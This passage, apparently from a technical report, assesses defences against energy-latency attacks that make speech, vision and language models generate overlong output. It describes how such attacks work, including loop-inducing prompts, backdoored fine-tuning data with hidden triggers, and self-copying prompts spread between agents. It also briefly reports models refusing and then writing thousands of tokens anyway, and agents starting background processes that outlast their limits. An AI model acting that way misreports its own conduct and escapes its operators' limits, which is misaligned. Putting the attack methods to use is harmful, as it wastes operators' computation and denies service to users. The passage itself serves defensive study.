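Ordinary training is fast because the correct output is known in advance, so the model can process all of its tokens in parallel. Testing whether a disturbance causes a long output is slower because the model has to generate that output one token at a time. The model then has to process the output again so that the training procedure can calculate how to change the disturbance, and both steps repeat until the attack is strong enough.

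At roughly 13 milliseconds per token, the rate implied by the SlothSpeech timings, Whisper takes about 3.9 seconds to generate 300 tokens. Ten rounds of improving the disturbance take 39 seconds per recording, not counting the calculations between rounds. Processing recordings one at a time would take about four and a half days for 10,000 recordings, and about 101 years for the 680,000 hours of audio used to train the original Whisper models. Processing many recordings together would be much faster, but adversarial training would still be far more practical as a short final stage than throughout training.

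The required time should fall as training succeeds, because a model that stops sooner produces shorter outputs under attack. Results from unlikelihood training are encouraging. Welleck and colleagues also had to generate text during training, and about 750 updates with 100-token continuations were enough to remove most of the repetition.

Harmful text prompts are harder to find for training than harmful audio. Developers can change audio by tiny amounts and use the model's weights to calculate which way to adjust it, but a prompt consists of separate tokens, so finding a harmful prompt often involves trial and error. RecurrentGenerator, Yu and colleagues' search method, needed an average of 272 attempts to find each prompt that caused a loop. At that rate, with a cap of 2,000 tokens per attempt, one training example could require generating up to 544,000 tokens.

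A developer could save time by preparing a set of attacks once and reusing them during training. But those attacks target the model as it was before training, and the model can learn to resist them while remaining vulnerable to new ones. Similarly, if training uses disturbances found in ten rounds of search, an attacker who searches for a thousand rounds may find one that still works.

The limit ε also determines which attacks the training covers. A speech recogniser trained against disturbances 35 decibels quieter than the speech has no particular protection against louder ones, which an attacker can upload directly. Fluent attack prompts such as those from AutoDoS aren't small changes to an ordinary request, so they fall outside the limit too.

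### What a result on object detectors can show

In their survey's discussion of mitigations, Zhang and colleagues describe one use of adversarial training against efficiency attacks, a 2025 method called background-attentive adversarial training. It protects object detectors, which find and label things such as cars or pedestrians in an image. They report that the method restored the detectors' speed and stability under attack on edge devices, which are small computers that process data where it is collected. The survey's main text doesn't give figures for the recovery or for the accuracy the detectors lost on normal images.

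Attacks on detectors usually create false objects. A detector proposes many boxes that might contain something, then compares overlapping boxes to remove duplicates. If it compares every pair, 100 boxes require 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 boxes require about 50 million. Judging by its name, the defence probably concentrates on the background, where false objects can appear without covering real ones.

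The result suggests that a model can learn to resist attacks on its speed, not just on its accuracy. But the way sequence models generate output limits its practical value for them. A detector proposes all its boxes in a single pass, so each round of the inner maximum takes one forward and one backward pass, and extra boxes don't lead the detector to propose more. In a sequence model, each unnecessary token becomes part of the context for the next one, so a small failure to stop can grow into a loop. The detector result therefore can't show how much training a speech or language model would need, or how well it would then stop.

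### Repairing a sponge-poisoned model

An attacker who controls part of a model's training can make the model inefficient on every input, without crafting any inputs later. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on image classifiers in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*. Like sponge examples for classifiers, the attack leaves fewer zeros for energy-saving hardware to skip and keeps the network's answers accurate.

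To count the nonzero values in a way that training can optimise, Cinà and colleagues used

E = Σ φ² / (φ² + σ)

where φ is the output of one neuron and σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.0001, a value of 0 counts as 0, a value of 0.01 counts as 0.5, and a value of 1 counts as almost 1. The attacker subtracts λE from the ordinary training loss, which rewards nonzero values. To repair the model, its owner continues the training with λE *added* to the loss, so that nonzero values become a cost.

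The tests used two network designs and three sets of images. The energy figures in the table show simulated energy use with zero-skipping as a percentage of energy use without it, so 100 percent means the hardware saves no energy.

| Images and network | Energy, clean | Energy, poisoned | Energy, repaired | Accuracy, poisoned → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, ResNet18 | 75% | 92% | 77% | 90.9% → 90.4% |
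| Everyday objects, VGG16 | 69% | 89% | 71% | 87.9% → 85.5% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 77% | 97% | 86% | 92.9% → 92.7% |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 71% | 96% | 91% | 93.2% → 90.3% |
| Faces, ResNet18 | 67% | 98% | 56% | 78.1% → 78.0% |
| Faces, VGG16 | 63% | 98% | 56% | 79.7% → 78.7% |

The repair worked well for everyday objects and made the face classifiers more efficient than the clean ones. It was much less successful on traffic signs. For VGG16, it undid only about a fifth of the increase in energy use and reduced accuracy by nearly 3 percentage points.

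Repair also took about as much computation as training a new model. When Cinà and colleagues stopped the repair early, the model used more energy or was less accurate than one trained cleanly. They conclude that throwing a poisoned model away makes more economic sense than repairing it. This is a problem for the likely victims, who may have paid someone else to train the model because they couldn't afford to do it themselves.

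An energy limit at delivery wouldn't reliably catch the problem either. The clean models ranged from 63 to 77 percent, so a buyer would have to train a clean model for comparison to know what to expect from a new one. An attacker who knew the limit could also adjust λ to stay just below it.

These experiments concern classifiers that return a single label, although Zhang and colleagues list sponge poisoning among attacks that lengthen a language model's output. The worst-affected poisoned model used 57 percent more energy than its clean version, while the MORE attack multiplied Whisper's computation by about ten. The repair reduces computation inside the network but does not directly affect when a sequence model produces its end token.

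### Pruning as a cheaper repair

Pruning removes parts of a trained network that seem to contribute little, and developers already use it to fit models on small devices. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) tested whether pruning could also undo sponge poisoning. They poisoned small networks that recognise activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors, then removed between 10 and 50 percent of either the individual weights or the neurons.

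Removing 10 percent of the neurons markedly reduced energy use and delay while keeping accuracy similar. Accuracy fell with further removal, especially of whole neurons. Overall, removing weights preserved accuracy better and reduced delay more than removing whole neurons.

However, the energy measurements are weak evidence. The networks were so small that some readings fell below the precision of the measuring software and appeared as zero. Hasan and colleagues also ran the tests on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics processor, not on a phone or watch. Such processors normally take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so it isn't clear why setting a few weights to zero should save much time.

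Pruning also made the clean networks faster. The experiment therefore shows that a smaller network needs less computation, but not that pruning finds and removes the parts the attacker changed. A practical advantage of pruning is that the owner can do it after delivery without repeating the training.

Pruning seems less likely to help a language model that runs on too long. It might reduce the computation per token, but the model would still generate just as many tokens if its end token were delayed. Compressed language models also have their own repetition problems, which *FOCUS & RePAIR* examines.

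### A length limit learned from fine-tuning data

Some language models resist plain requests for endless text because of their training data. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024; not the team behind MORE) gave seven models 125 instructions to produce very long outputs. The requested outputs were repetition, recursive patterns, counting, long articles or source code, with target lengths of up to 16,000 items, words or lines. The models refused or stopped early, and their average output was below 2,000 tokens.

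Gao and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from example answers. If those answers are short, the model learns to give short answers, even if it was trained on much longer documents earlier. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, one with a long, repetitive answer. The longer that answer was, the longer the model's output became when they asked for repetition.

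The limit seems specific to the type of request. In the same experiment, answers to the other four types didn't get longer. An average below 2,000 tokens also doesn't rule out much longer individual answers, particularly when the average includes refusals.

The limit also does not stop a loop that has already begun. After fine-tuning on ten ordinary examples, GPT-4o wrote an average of 489 tokens when asked for repetition. Yet Hammouri and colleagues made GPT-4o loop up to a cap of 4,096 tokens with almost every random word they tried. Short training answers may teach a model to decline or shorten an obvious request without teaching it to break out of a loop.

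Newer reasoning models can write far more than 2,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B averaged 12,700 tokens on the competition problems in *ReasoningBomb*. Much of that was presumably reasoning, so the figure doesn't measure how long the final answer gets when a user asks for an enormous text. A developer who wants the model to write long reports also has to train it on long answers, which would weaken this accidental protection.

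In the main experiment on this attack, called P-DoS, one poisoned example among ten fine-tuning examples was enough to remove the limit. It contained a repetitive answer of the maximum length. After fine-tuning, which cost less than a dollar, both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ran to the cap of 16,384 tokens on every test request that asked for repetition. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o's quality score stayed at 9.4 out of 10 and its average answer length barely changed, from 321 to 316 tokens, so a standard quality check would have missed the tampering.

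Long answers in the other formats were less effective. Putting one, three or five long articles or programs in the fine-tuning data did not produce runaway output. The models learned regular patterns much more easily. A company that offers fine-tuning can therefore check uploaded data for very long answers that consist mostly of repetition. It can also ask the finished model to repeat something and check whether it stops.

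If the company finds a poisoned example, it can delete it and repeat the fine-tuning from the original model. With ten examples, this takes far less work than the repair that Cinà and colleagues describe. But the company needs an original model it can trust. Gao and colleagues also consider an attacker who publishes a complete model and ties the endless output to a hidden trigger. Such a model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so testers who ask it for repetition would probably find nothing.

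## What deployed systems do

Most of the defences described so far exist only as experiments, but the code that OpenAI (2022) released with Whisper includes one, a check for repetition in finished text. Operators of other models can limit output length, processing time or the number of requests, and these limits work regardless of what makes the output long.

### Whisper's fallback

Whisper transcribes a recording in windows of 30 seconds. For each window, it works as follows:

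1. It produces a transcript at temperature 0.
2. It calculates two figures for the finished text: how well the text compresses and the average logarithm of its tokens' probabilities.
3. If the compression ratio is above 2.4 or the average log probability is below −1.0, it decodes the same window again at temperature 0.2, then at 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0.
4. It keeps the first transcript that passes both checks. If none passes, it keeps the last one.

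Documentation hosted by Mintlify in 2026 lists the same thresholds and temperatures. By default, OpenAI's code limits each attempt to 224 tokens, half of the 448 that Whisper's decoder can hold. The other half can hold text from the previous window, which helps Whisper continue a sentence. The 448-token figure also appears in the code of SpeechBrain, a speech toolkit.

An average log probability of −1.0 is a geometric mean probability of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, per token. An ordinary sentence in *Create transcription*, a page of OpenAI's technical documentation, averages −0.29, or about 0.75 per token.

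*Whisper's Broken Record*, an essay by someone who uses the model regularly, claims that looping text tends to have an unusually low average probability. That may be true when a loop begins, but Xu and colleagues found that each repeat makes the next more likely. An established loop should therefore pass the probability check, so only the compression check is likely to catch it.

### A compression ratio, worked through

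Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* explains that the compression ratio is the length of the text divided by its length after compression. Whisper compresses the text with zlib, a common program that replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to an earlier copy.

In one of MORE's sample transcripts, Whisper repeats "and her voice," about 100 times. With the space after it, the phrase has 15 characters. These are the approximate ratios for different numbers of copies:

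| Copies | Characters | Bytes after compression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 60 | 25 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 75 | 25 | 3.0 |
| 55 | 825 | 30 | 27.5 |

Compressing a single copy makes it longer because zlib adds a few bytes. Four copies narrowly pass the check and five fail it. About 55 copies fit into 224 tokens, so a loop that fills the whole transcript is very easy to recognise.

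A loop is harder to detect when it follows ordinary text. Suppose 300 characters of normal speech compress to 200 bytes, a ratio of 1.5. Adding 12 copies of a 15-character phrase would raise the ratio only to about 2.4. Varied text passes even when it is unnecessary, so only the length limit stops it.

### How the fallback can add computation

Whisper checks its output only after a decoding attempt has finished. By then, a loop that never produces the end token has already run to the 224-token limit. Retrying can improve the transcript but can't recover that computation. A detector that runs during generation can stop a loop early.

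If all six attempts reach the 224-token limit, the model generates 1,344 tokens for one window. That is about 62 times the average of 21.8 tokens for the clean LibriSpeech recordings in the MORE experiments. Without the fallback, the maximum would be about 10 times the average. SlothSpeech's timings imply a rate of 13 milliseconds per token. At that rate, the six attempts would take about 17 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an average clean recording.

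Whisper's command-line program also generates five candidate transcripts in parallel at each temperature, which raises the maximum to 6,720 tokens. Ordinary recordings get five candidates too, so an attack still multiplies the token count by about the same factor. The program runs the encoder again for each attempt.

Most loops would probably use fewer tokens than the maximum. Suppose the first attempt loops, and each later attempt has a 50 percent chance of looping to the limit and otherwise ends correctly after 22 tokens. The average total is then about 460 tokens, or 21 times the normal length.

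There appears to be no published test of SlothSpeech or MORE with the fallback on. Gao and colleagues used copies of Whisper from Hugging Face, a public library of models, and don't mention the fallback. Several of their average transcript lengths were above OpenAI's default limit of 224 tokens, so they almost certainly didn't use that limit either. Their looping transcripts would fail the compression check, but it is unclear whether the disturbance would still work at higher temperatures. If it did, Whisper would generate up to 1,344 tokens per window, more than four times the average that MORE achieved on Whisper-base.

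### The fallback in ordinary use

The GDELT Project, which analyses news media, ran a rare comparison of Whisper with the fallback on and off. With the fallback on, it transcribed and translated a broadcast using four Whisper models, and the results changed from one run to the next. Whisper's creators had explained that this happens when the model's confidence is low, most often because of a repetition loop, and the program tries higher temperatures. Switching off the fallback made the results consistent, but repeated text then replaced more than half of the broadcast.

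This is good evidence that the fallback suppresses loops that arise naturally, although it comes from a single broadcast. However, according to Whisper's creators, text from the highest temperature is less likely to loop but also less likely to be correct. OpenAI writes in its description of the model that beam search and changing the temperature reduce repetition "to some degree" but "not perfectly".

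A loop in one window can also cause a loop in the next, because Whisper normally receives the previous transcript as context. *Whisper's Broken Record* attributes many loops to long silences, when the model has little information besides that transcript. If Whisper needed a temperature above 0.5 to transcribe a window, it doesn't pass the earlier text to the next one. Users can turn off this context entirely, which makes loops less likely but can make the transcript inconsistent between windows.

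A change meant to save computation once weakened the fallback. SemanticDiff's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* records the change, which skipped further attempts when the model classified a window as silent, even if the text was repetitive. The program could then treat the window as speech because the text had a high average probability, so repetitive text could end up in the transcript without a second attempt. SemanticDiff's *Bugfix* records the correction, which skips further attempts on silent windows only when the text has failed the probability check.

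Someone who uses Whisper through other software may not have the fallback. The transcription function in *Source code for expert.data.annotation.transcribe* has an efficiency setting that keeps the threshold of 2.4 but reduces the list of temperatures to 0 alone, so there is no second temperature to try. *Whisper's Broken Record* says that many local installations didn't follow OpenAI's recommended settings, and that many production systems search finished transcripts for repeated phrases and delete them. It gives no figures for either claim. Deleting the repeats makes the transcript readable but doesn't save the computation used to generate them.

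### What a token cap guarantees

A token cap limits output length without any need to detect the attack. If C is the cap and m is the average length of normal output, one attempt can produce at most C/m times the normal output. For Whisper, with an average of 21.8 tokens, that is about 21 times at the full 448 tokens and about 10 times at OpenAI's default of 224. These limits apply whether the output loops or varies, even if the attacker knows the cap.

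A cap is much less effective when normal answers vary widely in length. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) measured answers to ordinary chatbot requests under a cap of 5,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet averaged 310 tokens and GPT-5 averaged 1,933, so an attacker could get up to 16 times the average output from Claude Sonnet but only 2.6 times from GPT-5. GPT-5's normal answers are six times as long, so the lower multiple doesn't mean it is safer.

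Lowering the cap also affects people who need long answers. LMQL, a language for programming model queries, sets a default cap of 2,048 tokens and returns an error if the model hasn't produced a valid result by then. Feiglin and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1,066 tokens for the length of GPT-5's answers. If those lengths were normally distributed, this cap would cut off almost half of the answers. It would be even more restrictive for the competition problems in *ReasoningBomb*, whose answers averaged about six times the cap. A user whose answer stops halfway has often paid for something useless and may send the request again.

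For translation and transcription, the operator can base the cap on output length on the length of the input. OpenNMT's *Decoding features* describes a maximum output length that the operator can set when calling a translation model. If translations rarely have more than twice as many tokens as the original, a cap of three times the input length would leave nearly all of them intact. This method doesn't suit a chatbot, because a one-line request can justify a long report.

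The guarantee also covers only one attempt by the model. Whisper can make six attempts per window, and an hour of audio contains at least 120 windows. If every attempt reached the default limit, Whisper would generate more than 160,000 tokens for that hour.

The number of windows isn't always fixed. Whisper can start each new window at the last timestamp the model generated, which may be only 0.02 seconds further into the recording. If that timestamp didn't advance, the program could process the same window forever without exceeding the token cap. SemanticDiff's *Update decoding.py* records that OpenAI fixed an "endless loop" in Whisper's decoding. An operator therefore needs a limit on the whole job as well as on each attempt.

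### Energy and time cut-offs

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a cut-off on energy or time. The operator measures how much normal inputs use, sets a threshold above that level, and returns an error when an input exceeds it. In their English-to-German test, normal inputs used 8.6 joules and the attack used 28 times as much. A 20-joule cut-off would have limited the attack to 2.3 times the normal level.

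An energy limit covers attacks that a token cap misses, such as inputs that produce fewer of the zero values that some hardware skips to save energy. The limit is harder to apply on a server that processes many requests together, because the meter measures the whole processor's energy use rather than each request's share.

Elapsed time is easier to measure but depends on how busy the server is. Suppose a normal answer takes 5 seconds and the cut-off is 15. If an attack makes the server four times slower, that answer would take 20 seconds, so the server cuts it off even though its sender did nothing unusual. Limiting the processor time for each request would be fairer.

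A cut-off can also cause the failure that an attacker wants. A phone can reasonably stop a model and show an error message to save its battery, but a car's obstacle detection has to produce an answer. Such a system must work safely even when the computation takes the longest time allowed, or have a safe alternative for when the model doesn't finish.

### Rate limits, budgets and queues

Rate limits count requests, not the tokens they produce. If a user may send 60 requests a minute and the average answer has 310 tokens, ordinary use produces up to 18,600 tokens a minute. An attacker who makes every answer reach a 5,000-token cap produces 300,000 with the same number of requests.

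A token budget limits total token use directly, but the server doesn't know how long an answer will be when it begins. Suppose a user has a budget of 20,000 tokens a minute and each request is capped at 5,000. If the server subtracts tokens only when an answer finishes, the user can start 60 requests at once and use 300,000 tokens before the budget takes effect. If the server instead reserves the full cap for each request and returns the unused part afterwards, the user can run only four requests at once, although the budget would cover 64 average answers. A lower cap for users who don't need long answers would reduce this problem.

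Budgets also have to apply to individual users. Feiglin and colleagues describe a bank whose customer-support chatbot receives requests designed to produce long, irrelevant answers. A budget for the bank's whole account prevents an enormous bill, but the attacker can use it all up and leave nothing for genuine customers. The bank needs a separate budget for each customer, and even that fails if one person can open many accounts.

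A long answer also takes up part of the server's capacity while it is being generated. The average number of attacks in progress is the number that arrive per second multiplied by how many seconds each one lasts. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests at once and generates one token every 20 milliseconds for each of them. An attack of 5,000 tokens lasts 100 seconds, so one attack per second would fill the server. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the same rate of attacks would take up only 20 of the 100 places. If each user could run only two requests at a time, an attacker would need 50 accounts to fill the server.

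When the system is full, round-robin scheduling or PD3F's reputation scores can determine who waits, but neither adds capacity. Zhang and colleagues cite the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, when heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computation its reasoning needed disrupted the service without any attack.

### Limits for agents and published guidance

An agent can call a model many times for one task, so its operator needs a step limit as well as a token cap. With 25 steps and 4,096 output tokens per step, a task can generate up to 102,400 tokens. The agent may also have to read its growing history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that history, the agent reads a total of 325,000 tokens over 25 steps, unless the server saves and reuses earlier calculations.

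A step limit on one agent doesn't cover work it passes to others. Zhang and colleagues describe CORBA, an attack in which prompts copy themselves from agent to agent and keep the whole group busy. They also cite agents that started background processes with no clear stopping condition. These processes could continue after the agent reached its limit. A shared budget for the whole task would cover both cases if it included every agent and process the task starts.

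LeechHijack, another attack in the survey, makes an agent do extra work for the attacker while its output still looks normal. A limit restricts this extra work but doesn't reveal the attack.

OWASP, a security organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, includes "Unbounded Consumption" as the tenth entry in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. Feiglin and colleagues summarise this risk as excessive or uncontrolled generation that degrades or interrupts a service. They associate runaway agents with a separate entry on giving agents too much freedom to act.

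Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (*Securing AI Systems*, 2025) identify energy-latency attacks in two other lists. The US standards institute NIST uses that name, while MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues attack methods, lists them under "Cost Harvesting". Kiribuchi and colleagues praise OWASP's list as practical but note that it contains little about attackers' capabilities or the technical basis of their methods. An entry in any of these lists can alert operators to the risk, but it doesn't show how often attacks occur or how well a particular limit works.

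### How much a request for brevity helps

*BenchOverflow* tests whether readable prompts, written without access to a model's weights, can cause overlong answers. Feiglin and colleagues used GPT-4o to write more than 300 prompts for each of nine strategies, such as demanding an extreme length or asking for a long public-domain text in full. They ran 100 prompts per strategy four times on each of nine models, with answers capped at 5,000 tokens. For comparison, they used 100 ordinary requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

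In all nine models, the test prompts produced longer answers than the ordinary requests did. Generation stopped at 5,000 tokens, so the experiment can't show how much longer the answers would have become. Ordinary requests rarely reached this cap. The prompts that reached it most often were those that demanded an extremely long answer and those with text that splits into unusually many tokens.

Some models refused a request on the grounds that it would take too long, then generated thousands of tokens anyway. When the prompt demanded an extreme length, Qwen3-4B refused 82 percent of the time and GPT-5 refused 10 percent, but both sometimes continued almost to the cap after refusing. An operator who counted refusals would therefore overestimate how well a model resists these prompts.

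Results from one model don't transfer reliably to another. Answer lengths for the same prompts correlated at about 0.7 between the two Llama models but only 0.23 between the two Gemma models. For some models, the length of the answer to the same prompt also varied by more than 1,000 tokens between runs. Operators who change models would have to repeat the test and run each prompt several times.

Feiglin and colleagues then added a fixed reminder to be concise and precise. The reminder shortened answers to most kinds of test prompt, and models that said they would give a short version now usually did. It worked less well on prompts that exploit how text splits into tokens, and some answers still reached the cap.

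The reminder also changed the answers to ordinary requests. A language model judged whether each answer was full, partial or missing:

| Model | Average tokens | Full answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 → 1,365 | 93.2% → 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 → 112 | 90.2% → 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 → 51 | 93.2% → 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 465 → 150 | 62.5% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,301 → 152 | 85.8% → 45.5% |
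| Gemma 2 9B | 454 → 148 | 64.0% → 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 453 → 146 | 62.0% → 47.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 796 → 108 | 88.5% → 54.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 → 70 | 78.2% → 32.8% |

On average, the share of full answers fell from 80 to 56 percent. Almost all the loss came from full answers becoming partial ones, while missing answers stayed below 5 percent. Some users may prefer a short answer that the judge considered incomplete, so usefulness could have fallen less than the figures in the table. Feiglin and colleagues checked 100 judgements by hand and found high agreement, but they didn't measure user satisfaction.

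Most of the savings in normal service would come from ordinary requests. Suppose Qwen3 8B receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks that reach 5,000 tokens. Ordinary answers use about 130 million tokens and attacks use 0.5 million. The reminder would save about 115 million tokens from the ordinary answers, so an operator might reasonably use it to reduce costs. But it would make a large share of those answers less complete, which is hard to justify as protection against 100 attacks.

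### Why widespread use isn't proof

Operators may use a defence for years without learning whether it stops attackers. The designers' stated aim for Whisper's fallback was to improve unreliable transcripts. It clearly helps with accidental loops, which may disappear when the temperature changes. But an attacker can search for a disturbance that works at several temperatures, and GDELT's comparison does not measure how often that search would succeed.

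A lack of reported attacks is also ambiguous. Attackers may have failed, or they may never have tried because other targets were more profitable. Operators may also have mistaken attacks for heavy use or kept them private. For outsiders to tell these possibilities apart, operators would have to publish how many suspicious requests arrived, how many got through and how much computation they used.

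In Hammouri and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's token cap ended the loops, but no loop detector stopped them earlier. The commercial models in *BenchOverflow* ran with their providers' default settings, and some still wrote almost 5,000 tokens. Those providers may have had no reason to intervene, since an attacker who asks for a long answer and pays for every token can look the same as a legitimate customer.

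## Tests against attackers who adapt, and attacks without loops

An attacker who knows how a defence works can look for inputs that it misses. Most of the tests described so far used attacks designed without the defence in mind. Those tests show how well a defence stops existing attacks, but not how much computation an informed attacker could still force.

### What a fair test needs

Let N(x) be the length of the output for input x without a defence, and D(x) the length with it. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence picks the input x* that maximises N, and a test on existing attacks measures D(x*). An attacker who knows about the defence picks the input that maximises D instead. Since D(x*) can't exceed the maximum of D, testing on existing attacks gives only a lower bound on the longest output an attacker can still cause.

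The gap can be large. Suppose the token cap is 4,000 and a detector stops every loop after 60 tokens. Without the defence, the attacker's best input causes a loop that reaches the cap, and the detector cuts that output by 98.5 percent. An attacker who knows about the detector would instead use an input that produces 2,500 varied tokens, so the defence reduces the worst case by only 37.5 percent.

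A fair test therefore includes the defence in the attacker's objective, so that the attacker searches for inputs with the defence switched on. Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked the audio defence Dompteur this way.

Testers also have to state the attacker's budget, including the number of attempts and any access to the model's weights. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an input that works, 100 attempts succeed about 10 percent of the time and 5,000 succeed about 99 percent of the time. The search in *ThinkTrap*, which used only the length of each answer as feedback, succeeded within 10,000 tokens on four of eight models and within 100,000 on the others. It cost only about $0.02 for DeepSeek-R1 and $0.44 for an OpenAI model. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) similarly argues for comparing attacks through the same query-only interface and measuring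 when generation stops.

Test results should include how many tokens the attacker can still make the model generate, including the largest number found. A success rate alone can mislead, because many studies count an attack as successful only if the output reaches the cap. A defence that stopped every output one token before the cap would score perfectly but save almost no computation.

### LoopLLM: a detector that checks single tokens

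In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) started repetition loops by adding a short meaningless string to an ordinary request. They used the weights of 12 open models to find these strings. One variant makes the model repeat a single token, and the other a phrase of five tokens.

As a defence, they stopped generation whenever the same token appeared too many times in a row. They ran each prompt 16 times and counted it as successful if at least three runs reached the cap. These are the success rates without and with the defence:

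| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token loops | 93% → 14% | 92% → 17% |
| Phrase loops | 79% → 76% | 75% → 74% |

If only the first variant had been tested, the defence would have appeared to cause a drop of 79 percentage points on Llama 3.1. An attacker who can choose between the two variants loses only 17 points, from 93% to 76%.

The defence was weaker than it needed to be. An exact-block detector that also compares blocks of five tokens should catch an exact phrase loop after three copies, or 15 tokens. Li and colleagues report neither their threshold nor a false positive rate. They also didn't optimise the phrase variant against the check, which doesn't cover phrases. The experiment therefore shows a gap in one very simple detector and provides little evidence about loop detection in general.

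The LoopLLM paper also considers a perplexity filter. Ordinary prompts had an average perplexity of 69, compared with 42 for LoopLLM's single-token variant, 125 for its phrase variant, and more than 4,000 for each of two older attacks. The paper concludes that LoopLLM resists such filters, which is plausible because repeated text is easy to predict. But it compares only averages and doesn't choose a threshold, so it doesn't show what share of the attack prompts a filter would catch. The paper also says that LoopLLM's prompts score below normal ones, which is true only of the single-token variant.

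Output entropy looks more promising. It averaged 0.28 for ordinary requests, 0.08 for single-token loops and 0.15 for phrase loops. Li and colleagues suggest stopping generation when entropy settles at a low level, but they don't test this. They expect the check to add substantial computation, although entropy is easy to calculate. The two older attacks left entropy near normal, so the check would probably miss them.

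Prompts built on two open Llama models also worked on commercial ones. They succeeded 43 percent of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 37 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a cap of 2,048 tokens. Any default protections in those services didn't prevent these loops.

### LingoLoop: six defences against altered images

LingoLoop changes each pixel of an image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels so that a vision-language model writes an endless description. The attacker needs the model's weights. *LingoLoop Attack* describes tests of six kinds of defence, more than most attack papers include.

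The first two were changes to the decoder, tested on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Verbose Images is an earlier attack of the same type. The table shows average output in tokens:

| Decoder setting | Ordinary images | Verbose Images | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty 1.05 (default) | 68 | 328 | 1,024 |
| Repetition penalty 1.10 | 66 | 265 | 1,024 |
| Repetition penalty 1.15 | 81 | 445 | 1,024 |
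| Penalty 1.05, no repeated token pairs | 207 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that banning loops didn't make the model stop. With no pair of tokens allowed to occur twice, the output couldn't contain a loop, but it still reached the cap under LingoLoop.

The ban may have made stopping harder, since it tripled the length of ordinary descriptions. The paper suggests that the model had to use longer phrasings. Another possible cause is that the ban also counted pairs in the prompt. If a full stop followed by the end token already appeared there, the model couldn't end its answer after a full stop.

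These settings weren't a strong test of decoder changes. The penalties stayed below the standard value of 1.2, the only ban tested was on repeated pairs, and nobody tried a frequency penalty.

Another defence monitored the size of the model's internal activations, which LingoLoop reduces. It flagged an output if the average size was more than a chosen number of standard deviations below normal. The most sensitive setting caught 88 percent of 50 attacks but also flagged 58 percent of 50 ordinary images. The least sensitive setting caught 38 percent of the attacks and flagged 4 percent of the ordinary images. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the least sensitive setting would flag about 105 legitimate requests for every attack it caught.

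The published false positive rates are also hard to explain. If the mean and standard deviation σ were calculated from the 50 ordinary images, those images' average squared distance from the mean would be σ², but the reported rates imply at least 1.5σ². Either the baseline came from other images or some of the rates are wrong, so the monitor may perform better or worse than the paper suggests.

The remaining three defences were an n-gram filter, whose recall was at most 68 percent, and two uses of other AI models:

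- GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the repetitive outputs and had to choose the most likely cause. Both blamed an internal glitch all 50 times, even when they could see the altered image. But the instructions had already told them that the output was abnormal, so the test measured whether they could identify the cause. An operator who only wants to stop the output doesn't need to know the cause.
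- Guardrail models, which screen for harmful content, classified all 50 attacks as harmless. The images and descriptions *were* harmless in the sense these models check for, so this was the wrong tool.

The attack wasn't adapted to any of these defences, which makes the decoder results more worrying, because an attacker who knew about the defences could only do better. But the tests omitted exact-block detectors, RecurrentDetector and all image filters, so they don't support the paper's broader conclusion that current defences can't handle the attack.

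LingoLoop was much weaker when the attacker didn't have the target's weights. It increased output ninefold on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose weights the attacker had. Images made for that model increased output only 1.8-fold on the 32-billion-parameter version.

### NaturalSloth: requests that need no tricks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *NaturalSloth* that ordinary-looking instructions for impractical, meaningless tasks can cause excessive output, without strange strings or altered images. They started with examples selected by people and used several cooperating AI agents to write more. The prompts worked on a wide range of open and commercial models, and the effect was stronger when they were combined with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safety rules.

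In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024), by contrast, plain requests for very long outputs produced average lengths below 2,000 tokens, although the two studies used different requests.

Chen and colleagues report "significant limitations of existing defenses". Their abstract doesn't name the defences or give detection rates, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone had tuned them for such prompts. The prompts don't appear to be adapted to a particular defence, because the method is meant to produce varied ones.

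The finding is still plausible, because well-written, harmless requests give perplexity and content filters little to detect. A defence would have to recognise that the task is pointless, which is a matter of judgement. Someone could train a classifier on the NaturalSloth prompts, but a fair test would have to use *kinds* of request that were missing from the training set, because the classifier might only have learned to recognise the dataset.

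### Why needless reasoning escapes loop detectors

A loop detector won't catch a model that works through one new case after another, because few phrases recur and a counter of exactly repeated blocks keeps resetting to zero.

*ReasoningBomb* describes a model trained to write short puzzles that cause very long reasoning. The shortest set of puzzles averaged 60 tokens per prompt but led to about 17,100 tokens of output across ten models. A set with longer prompts led to about 18,800.

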